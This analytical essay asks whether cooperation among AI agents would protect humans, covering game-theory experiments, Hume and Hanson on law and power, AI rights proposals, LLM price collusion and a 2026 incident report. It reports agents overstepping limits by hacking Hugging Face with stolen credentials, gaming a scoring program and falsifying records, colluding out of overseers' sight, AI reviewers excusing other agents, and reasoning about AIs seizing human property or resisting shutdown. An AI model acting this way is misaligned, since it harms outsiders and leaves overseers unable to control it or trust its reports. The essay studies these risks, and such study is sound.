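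Experiments that run over generations are also harder to interpret because a model can change strategies as it passes them on. In the donor game, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that this might account for some of the trend. If Claude tends to make strategies slightly more generous when it rewrites them, its societies would become more generous even if the survivors were chosen at random.

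*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test whether selection caused a change in agents' behavior, although its agents did arithmetic instead of cooperating. The agents were twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different instructions. In one market, agents were fined for wrong answers, and those that went bankrupt were replaced by new agents with altered copies of a successful agent's instructions. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a control group without payments, where agents were removed at random, it still rose from 38% to 67%. This second rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it was half as large as the first. Without the control group, a reader would have credited all of the improvement to selection. The donor game needs a similar control to show how much of its cooperation evolved.

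The experiments support the original argument's game theory fairly well, since cooperators did prosper when agents kept interacting for a long time and errors were rare. They give much less support to the main claim of the evolutionary version, that AIs will arrive at cooperation by themselves. They mostly show Hall's preferred alternative, in which AIs start out with a morality that humans worked out first. Hall expected designers to build AIs out of human ideas, and in a way they have, though less selectively than he had hoped.

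An inherited habit of cooperating has an advantage for safety, because a population that starts out cooperating doesn't first have to escape from mutual defection. But the next round of training can remove a habit that came from training, and an agent that didn't acquire the habit through reciprocity may not keep it under competition.

Pilgrim and colleagues' other market suggests how reciprocity could be lost. Agents paid for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote, and wrong answers cost them nothing. Agents that wrote less survived, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10% because the model relies on writing out the steps to get its sums right. The market didn't reward wrong answers, and the agents didn't know how it paid them. Checking a partner's record before each deal also takes tokens, so a market that charged for tokens could select against reciprocity even if it didn't reward cheating.

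## Would the AIs' norms protect humans?

In most of the experiments on language models, the players could help and hurt each other equally. Humans and advanced AIs might not be equal in this way. Hume considered a similar inequality in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He argued that rules about property and promises exist only because they are useful. Nobody claims to own the air, because there is plenty for everyone, and after a shipwreck people grab whatever will save them, no matter who owned it.

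Hume imagined creatures who live among humans and can reason, but are too weak in body and mind ever to resist. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that strictly speaking we would not owe them justice. They could keep their belongings only as long as we let them: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". *Hume on Resentment*, a study of this passage, reads Hume as limiting true society to rough equals, whose interests help to shape the conventions that create duties of justice.

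If we replace Hume's humans with AIs and his creatures with humans, we get the general form of the objection to premise 5. Hibbard and Goertzel worried about differences in intelligence, and Fox and Shulman about humans' inability to reward or punish. The weaker side in Hume's example is rational and could presumably keep a bargain, but the stronger side has no need to make one. Kindness might still protect us, but it would have to come from the AIs' design or training, since reciprocity gives them no reason for it.

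### When restraint pays

Humans would probably be weaker than the AIs but not completely helpless. Suppose a stronger agent gains *v* points a round by trading with a weaker one. It could instead seize goods worth *G* points, but this would end the trade and provoke retaliation that takes *r* points from it. Trading forever is worth *v*/(1 − δ), so the stronger agent does at least as well by showing restraint when *v*/(1 − δ) is at least *G* − *r*.

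The table illustrates this with δ at 0.95 and G at 150.

| Weaker agent | *v* | *r* | Restraint | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and able to retaliate | 10 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Useful but unable to retaliate | 10 | 0 | 200 | 150 |
| Of little use but able to retaliate | 1 | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Of little use and unable to retaliate | 1 | 0 | 20 | 150 |

A weaker agent that can't retaliate is safe if it brings in at least 7.5 points a round. One that brings in only 1 point has to be able to inflict a loss of 130 to be safe. The greatest danger for humans is that their contribution and their ability to retaliate fall together, as AIs learn to do human jobs and to defend themselves against human weapons.

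As with a takeover, patience doesn't necessarily make the stronger agent more restrained, and it can make it less so. Suppose seizing land would bring the agent 7.5 points a round, trade would bring 5 points a round, and retaliation for the seizure would subtract 100 points. When δ is 0.95, restraint is worth 100 points and seizure is worth 50 (150 from the land minus 100), so the agent trades. If the agent is more patient, with a δ of 0.99, restraint is worth 500 points and seizure is worth 650 (750 minus 100), so it takes the land.

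The condition also assumes that the weaker agent stops producing once it is robbed, but slaveholders took people's labour as well as their property. If an agent can force others to work, the threat to stop trading protects only those who produce much more when they are free.

### Widgets and doohickeys

Hall used the law of comparative advantage to argue that unequal agents would still trade. In Hall's example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. You therefore give up two widgets for each doohickey you make, but Joe gives up only one.

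In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes 8 doohickeys, and you trade 12 of your widgets for his doohickeys. You then have 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe has 12 widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours. Hall concluded that AIs would benefit from trading with humans even if they became much more productive than us.

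The example shows that trading with Joe is better for you than ignoring him, but it doesn't compare trading with robbing him. Trade saves you half an hour a day, enough time to make 4 widgets. If you were an AI that could copy itself, and Joe's workshop and electricity could run a copy, taking them would bring you another 64 widgets a day.

Joe also might not earn enough to live on. Suppose he has to buy electricity that an AI could use to make 64 widgets. The AI would be willing to pay almost 64 widgets for it, but Joe earns only 12. Like working horses, he could lose his livelihood without anybody stealing from him.

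Some futurists, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, expected governments to redistribute wealth once robots did all the work. Hall doubted the philosophy behind such schemes and expected very intelligent machines to discard theories that were flawed and "obviously rigged for our benefit". He thought that AIs might refuse to deal with humans if we turned out to be the least honest creatures around. This fits badly with his economic argument, but it is plausible when the gains from trade are small. If Joe's doohickeys are so unreliable that checking them takes half an hour a day, you gain nothing by dealing with him.

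### Laws that AIs need for themselves

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Robin Hanson argued that law matters more than whether future robots have the right values. Most of the experts at a workshop he had just attended thought the right values were essential. Hanson compared humans to retirees. Someone choosing a country to retire to looks for low prices and protection from thieves, and has little reason to study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Once robots far surpassed us, we might no longer be able to earn a living from our work, but we could still live on what we own, as many retirees do. If the robots used the same law with us as among themselves, our savings could buy us "a comfortable if not central place" in their world.

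This is an important addition to Hume's example, in which only the victims could retaliate. Retired humans would have a *v* close to zero and could do little damage themselves, but other AIs could supply the *r*. An AI that robbed a human would break a law that all the AIs relied on.

The AIs could still exempt humans from the law and share out our property. Hanson answered this objection the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He pointed out that people today could agree to rob and kill the retired, but don't. Agreeing on such a plan takes a lot of effort, and many of the attackers would worry about being next, like the conspirators in Bostrom's example. A group well integrated into society would also hear about the plan early and could retaliate against whoever proposed it, or suggest a different victim.

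Suppose each AI owns property worth 100 points and would gain 5 from taking everything humans own. An AI should leave humans alone if robbing them raises its risk of losing everything later by more than 5 percentage points. If humans own so little that each AI would gain only half a point, an extra risk of half a percentage point is enough to deter it. Humans might therefore be safer owning a small share of a very rich world than owning a large share.

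However, the extra risk depends on how readily one robbery leads to another. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, which is otherwise fairly sympathetic to Hanson, warns about clear dividing lines. If the line between humans and AIs is obvious, an AI that turns against humans can expect other AIs to side with it without organising a conspiracy. The AIs may also see humans as a special case and worry less about being robbed next. If the robbery adds only 1 percentage point to each AI's risk in our example, each comes out 4 points ahead.

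The AIs might be able to reduce the risk further by showing one another their code. They could all adopt a program that permits robbing humans but punishes any attack on an AI. Sharing code would make the law among AIs dependable, and it would also make it safer for them to leave humans unprotected.

Hanson's example of the retired is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most people don't want to rob their grandparents. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests looking instead at groups that get little sympathy, such as criminals and hated minorities. It reports an impression that societies often treat these groups terribly, but usually much better than they would without law. This gives Hanson some support, though it is only an impression, and even unpopular groups usually have a few sympathisers.

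Both posts recommend mixing humans and AIs to make it harder to exclude humans from protection. Hanson wanted uploads, software copies of human minds, to live and work with ordinary people, and wanted both groups to lend and sell to each other through the same institutions. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* adds that a wide variety of robots, and of combinations of robots and humans, would blur the line between the two. If AIs and humans owned companies together and owed each other money, many AIs would lose something when humans lost their rights. Hanson's reassurance also depends on robots gaining power gradually and peacefully and respecting the law at each step, so it gives little comfort about a hard takeoff.

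### Inferiors and superiors

An AI might also spare weaker creatures because it could one day be the weaker party. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge attributed a "Meta-Golden Rule" to the mathematician I. J. Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Hall reported that nobody had been able to find it in Good's writings and suggested that Vinge might deserve the credit.

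Following the rule benefits an AI only if its superiors treat it according to how it treated others. Suppose an AI loses 10 points by sparing humans, and it has a 10% chance of meeting a superior that could destroy something worth 1,000 points to it. Sparing humans is worthwhile if a good record raises the AI's chance of being safe in that encounter by at least 10 percentage points.

A superior would have this reason to reward good records only if it feared superiors of its own. The most powerful AI has none, so if it knows it is the most powerful, it can ignore the rule. The second most powerful then gains nothing from a good record, so it has no reason to reward the third, and so on down the ranking. This is like the repeated game with a known last round, in which cooperation unravels from the end. Uncertainty about rank could prevent this, because an AI may not know whether someone will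 build a more powerful one or whether older, more powerful machines exist elsewhere in the universe.

That gives a cautious AI some reason for mercy, but how much is unclear. An AI with a decisive advantage could stop anyone from building its superior. It would also have to guess which inferiors a superior would care about, and it might treat weaker AIs well while ignoring humans. Humans also have a rather weak claim under the rule, given how we treat animals.

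### How humans have treated the weak

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who called godlike machines "artilects", expected that humans would seem to them as mice seem to us. People mostly ignore mice in fields, but they poison them in kitchens and experiment on them in laboratories, and they don't need to hate mice to do so. Hall, who was much more hopeful, acknowledged that humanity's nearest relatives died out as our ancestors spread across the globe, and he called this extermination.

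Hume's own examples are hardly more encouraging. He thought that humans already stood in this relation to animals, and that Europeans, imagining themselves in the same position toward the native peoples of America, threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The Europeans did not show the gentleness that he thought the powerful owed the weak. They were also wrong to think that these peoples could not resist, and a stronger party that underestimates *r* may attack even when restraint would be in its interest.

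The value of trade changed over time too. European fur traders in North America depended on native hunters and often had good relations with them. Settlers who wanted farmland had much more to gain by taking it. The law did not reliably protect the weaker side either. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but the federal government drove most of the Cherokee out six years later. White Americans went on enforcing contracts among themselves and had little reason to fear that they would be next. Hanson's argument is threatened if AIs could exempt humans from their norms with as little risk to themselves.

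Hanson acknowledged that violence is more common between groups that live apart, citing wars between neighbouring nations and slave revolts. A commenter on his second post objected that attempts to exterminate whole groups had also been common over the previous two centuries, though perhaps killing a smaller share of the world's people than before.

Hume's remaining example is more hopeful. He wrote that men in every country, if united, were strong enough to keep women in subjection, but that women could usually break up the alliance and gain a share of society's rights. Hume credited women's charm and overestimated how far they had succeeded, but his example shows that a weaker group can be safer if it has ties to individual members of the stronger one. Hanson wanted integration for much the same reason, and humans might benefit from particular AIs as allies.

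People have also extended protection to more and more outsiders. Hume's explanation was that rules of justice began within families and spread to larger societies as people formed connections with them and learned how useful the rules were. Hall agreed that groups gain trade and security by uniting their moral codes, but he expected this to happen only where competition for resources was not too great. On either account, AIs that had extended protection to humans could withdraw it if they stopped needing us or began to compete with us for land and energy.

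Wild animals are a good test, because they can't trade or keep agreements. Hanson claimed that people only pay lip service to wild animals. A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* replied that every generation of Americans since Theodore Roosevelt had supported stronger protections for them, but conceded that people now compete with these animals less than they used to. Both may be right. Many people care about wild animals, and protecting them is easier when it requires few sacrifices.

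The historical record fits the condition for restraint fairly well. Weaker groups have usually done better when they were useful, when they had powerful friends, or when nobody wanted what they had. The main exceptions are campaigns such as the one against slavery, but they relied on human sympathy, which an AI might not share.

### Legal rights for AIs

Humans could try to improve the terms of trade by giving AIs rights, rather than relying on AIs to respect human rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect AGIs to have goals that humans don't want, which would bring the two sides into conflict. They use formal models to argue that current law is likely to trap both sides in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side's dominant strategy would be to destroy the other or permanently disempower it, even though the conflict would be very harmful to both.

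*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, so that humans and AIs could make many small exchanges that benefit both. In a commentary for LawAI, a research institute, Salib and Goldstein point out that the law already gives such rights to corporations and states. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would do little for human safety. Such a right might spare an AI some suffering, but it would give the AI nothing to trade with humans.

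The earlier condition shows why trade could matter. Suppose again that G is 150, *r* is 100 and δ is 0.95. An AI that can't own anything gets nothing from peaceful trade, so it does better by attacking, which brings it 50 points. If contracts and property bring it 3 points a round, peace is worth 60 points, which is more than it would get by attacking. The same reasoning applies to humans, who would lose a profitable partner by destroying the AI.

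A promise not to attack would achieve less than trade. *Beyond Control*, a summary of the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a peace based only on such a promise could collapse after even a slight change in the balance of power, because either side might then prefer to strike first. Trade gives both sides a continuing reason to keep the peace. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) cites Salib and Goldstein for the related idea that private rights would let humans and AIs make credible commitments. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that a stable legal status could also give advanced AIs an incentive to cooperate.

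But as humans become weaker, trade has to become more valuable to keep the peace. If the retaliation humans can threaten falls from 100 points to 50, the AI needs to gain 5 points a round from trade, and if it falls to nothing, the AI needs 7.5. Property rights may even speed up humans' loss of power, because they let AIs accumulate wealth and power legally. The proposal is therefore most convincing while humans can still do AIs considerable harm and still do work that AIs couldn't otherwise get done.

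For the proposal to work beyond that period, AIs would need to enforce the law themselves. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should own their weights (the learned numbers that determine their behaviour) and the computing resources they need to exist. It argues that AIs would value these rights as protection against one another as well as against humans. This is the same argument as Hanson's and has the same weakness, because AIs could enforce property rights among themselves while ignoring ours.

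Rights for AIs could also make it harder to switch them off, which is one of the few ways humans can retaliate. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that societies already balance rights against safety, as when police detain a suspect. It points out that most security professionals would rather bring in a cooperative suspect than clear a minefield in a hailstorm, even though mines have no rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* adds that, unlike a person, an AI can go offline for a while without permanent harm.

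An AI that trusted the legal process might well accept a temporary shutdown, since resisting would put its property and contracts at risk. But this argument is much weaker for a permanent shutdown. An AI has little to gain by cooperating with an inspection that might show it is too dangerous to restart, and a dangerous AI is the one most likely to know what the inspection would find.

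## When AI agents cooperate, who bears the cost?

Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. The table below shows each seller's profit per round if each has costs of 1 per unit and can charge either 1.80 or 1.60. It uses the demand formula from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; revised August 2026). Your profit comes first in each cell.

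| | Other charges 1.80 | Other charges 1.60 |
|---|---|---|
| **You charge 1.80** | 32.7, 32.7 | 21.8, 36.3 |
| **You charge 1.60** | 36.3, 21.8 | 27.2, 27.2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 1.80 is the cooperative move. If each seller would respond to a price cut by charging 1.60 from then on, neither gains by cutting its price as long as δ is above about 0.4. When both charge 1.80 instead of 1.60, the sellers together earn about 11 more per round and their customers lose about 17. The customers can buy less, which limits how much the sellers can profitably charge, but they are not part of the sellers' bargain.

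### Pricing programs

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to collude. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error in which a program estimates how much profit each price will eventually bring and corrects the estimate as it goes. After long training, they charged more than competing sellers normally would. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices, and the punishment faded over several rounds. This is reciprocity with some forgiveness, and customers bear the cost by paying higher prices.

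Few businesses would have used those programs, because training them was slow and costly and competitors could easily exploit them once trained. Language models don't need that training. Fish and colleagues had two of them set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each model received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention retaliation or collusion. The models could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them that their competitor was an AI.

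The competitive price in this market is 1.47. At that price, neither seller could gain by changing its own price in a single round. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. GPT-4 charged 1.69 on average when its instructions included a reminder that lower prices usually sell more. It charged more, sometimes above the monopoly price, when the instructions only repeated the emphasis on profit. Fish and colleagues repeated the second test in February 2026 with a much newer model, GPT-5.2. Its average price was 1.79 and its average profit 27.19, both about 22% above the competitive level.

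It is less clear that punishment kept these prices up. With the instructions that led to higher prices, GPT-4 responded to a competitor's price cut by lowering its own next price by about a tenth as much. At that rate, if a seller permanently cut its price from 1.80 to 1.60, its competitor's price would eventually fall only to about 1.76. The seller would then earn 34.7 a round, up from 32.7. The average response was therefore too weak to deter a price cut, although the models may respond more strongly to large cuts than to typical ones.

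Fear of retaliation seems to have raised prices somewhat. When Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the games and replaced a model's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the model charged about 0.04 more than it had originally. Telling the models that earlier profit is better than later profit, which should weaken cooperation, left prices almost unchanged at 1.69. It also made their plans 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future.

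### What lowers the prices

The similarity that Goertzel and Pitt wanted in a community of AIs may also make collusion easier. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of identical, patient agents raised prices by 22% when they used DeepSeek-R1 and by 57% when they used a recent closed model. Differences between the agents weakened the collusion. In one of Fish and colleagues' tests, two sellers with different instructions both still charged more than the competitive price, but the one that charged less earned more. Customers benefit when sellers are tempted to undercut each other, so some of the traits that would make a society of AIs more harmonious would also harm outsiders.

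Telling agents to avoid collusion can also help. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, this instruction brought prices down to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to cost. But *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that a warning only partly solved the problem with DeepSeek-V3.1. When sellers expected to pay damages for high prices, their prices fell close to the competitive level, and adding a new competitor lowered them further. Sellers also have little reason to give their agents an instruction that removes nearly all their profit, so customers may need a regulator to require it.

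AI shopping assistants may not protect customers either. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers independently learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. Language models may also collude more when they can talk. Fish and colleagues cite an Andon Labs experiment, in a report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which models colluded through other means of communication. Opus 4.6 also cooperated often in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, so frequent cooperation in that game may be a bad sign for people outside it.

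### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. This is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. On July 8, one agent with an impossible task found a place where other agents could read its messages and asked them for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there.

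Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, independently investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to some of its private records. They also took over a machine that an uninvolved customer was renting from a cloud company.

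The attack was unnecessary even for the agents' own purposes. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they thought OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had got the answers. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face to help them fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting their answers.

METR had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour and list each one's apparent motives. An agent could have more than one motive. The investigators did not have time to check the results in detail.

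| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents, or reciprocity | 21 |

Nearly all of them were looking for something they could use themselves. But METR also found agents helping others when they had nothing to gain. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the others. When one wanted to delay such an experiment, another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its own result was already worthless and that the information would save hundreds. The reluctant agent's reasoning ended with "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice".

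Giving up a 2% chance of passing to raise 300 other agents' chances by one percentage point each is a good trade only for an agent that values their success as well as its own. Reciprocity is a poor explanation for this sacrifice, because an agent whose run is about to end has no later round in which anyone could return the favour. METR saw very few explicit exchanges of favours. It also did not notice any free-riding, which is surprising because every agent could read what the others had discovered.

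The agents' similarity is a better explanation. About 95% were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. Most or all of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Training may also have contributed. In some of its training and evaluation, OpenAI lets models delegate work to other agents and lets the agents communicate. A researcher told METR that agents had learned to collaborate in such cases. Some agents may therefore have treated a message from another agent as a legitimate instruction.

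The agents did develop rules for working together, which let them put a "hold" on shared equipment or veto one another's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, and at least 19 agents had posted keys by July 13. Within days, they had found a way to recognise one another, which reciprocity requires.

The agents did not always follow the rules. Some ignored holds, one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and another acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A few days is also too short to show whether the rules would have lasted once agents could gain by breaking them. METR mentions reports of other companies' agents improvising message boards, but every agent identified in this attack came from OpenAI, so the incident gives little indication of whether agents from competing companies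 would have trusted one another.

### Did any agent object?

Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Recognising this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it.

METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. The investigators may have missed other refusals, because they often searched only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time. But an agent that only stays away does not protect the victim while hundreds of others continue. Mutual policing requires it to stop the others or warn someone who can.

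The agents' veto system once protected an outsider. An agent had found access to an email account and considered using it to ask a researcher for a private dataset. It worried that this would be manipulative and asked the group for consent, and the plan was vetoed. According to a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the investigators' summary, the agent that vetoed the plan was the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and uploaded a malicious dataset. So the group could enforce a limit on how its members treated humans, but it still allowed them to break into a company.

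OpenAI did not learn of its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face from a warning by one of them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on July 19, and OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on July 20, a week after the attack had ended. If any agent tried to alert a human earlier, the warning did not get through.

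Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the investigators' short summary, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They put much more effort into deceiving the scoring program, and at least 96 of them falsified parts of their own records, mostly in small tests. But a human overseer who relied on those records would have been misled too.

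### AIs as judges of other AIs

The investigation accidentally tested whether AIs can police one another. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. It often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The reviewer failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents had approved the change.

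That is a serious fault in a judge, since a group's approval should not excuse what one of its members does to a victim. METR found no specific evidence that the reviewers lied, and other explanations are possible. GPT-5.6 Sol also made many ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data. A model that spends a long time reading someone's reasoning may tend to accept it, whoever wrote it. To test for loyalty to other AIs, the investigators would have had to give GPT-5.6 Sol similar records of a human hacker's work and see whether it was less forgiving.

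Other LessWrong commenters criticised the conditions of the investigation. OpenAI limited it to seven questions and a short period, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. OpenAI also did not let the investigators query the model that did most of the damage, and it could remove non-public information from their report. One commenter concluded that nobody should call the report independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to examine more data. OpenAI's limits matter more for questions about how the behaviour arose and how common it is than for the finding that hundreds of agents cooperated against an outsider, because the investigators had the agents' own messages.

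### Do AIs prefer other AIs?

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that language models went along with a majority against the correct answer 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about the majority's identity. The rate rose to 17.4% when the majority were AIs and humans were the other group. Sharing an arbitrary group with the majority raised it to 16.4%. Most of the effect may therefore come from sharing any group with the majority, with only about one percentage point due to the contrast between AIs and humans.

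Sharing a group with the majority affects humans' conformity much more than the models'. In a 1990 experiment that the paper cites, it raised people's conformity from 32% to 58%. The models also conformed somewhat more to a majority from their own model family, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agreeing with AIs is also different from favouring them when humans would suffer.

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) uses a more direct test, in which 64 agents divide rewards between members of two groups. In one version both groups are agents, and in the other the agents are told that one group is entirely human. The paper calls the agents' bias "belief-dependent", meaning it varies with what they believe about the other group. If this holds outside the laboratory, how an AI treats people could depend on whether it realises they are people, which is often hard to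 tell online.

However, AIs can harm outsiders without favouring their own kind. The sellers in Fish and colleagues' study kept prices high without knowing that they were competing with another AI. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were seeking information for their own tasks. Removing all favouritism towards AIs would leave both motives in place.
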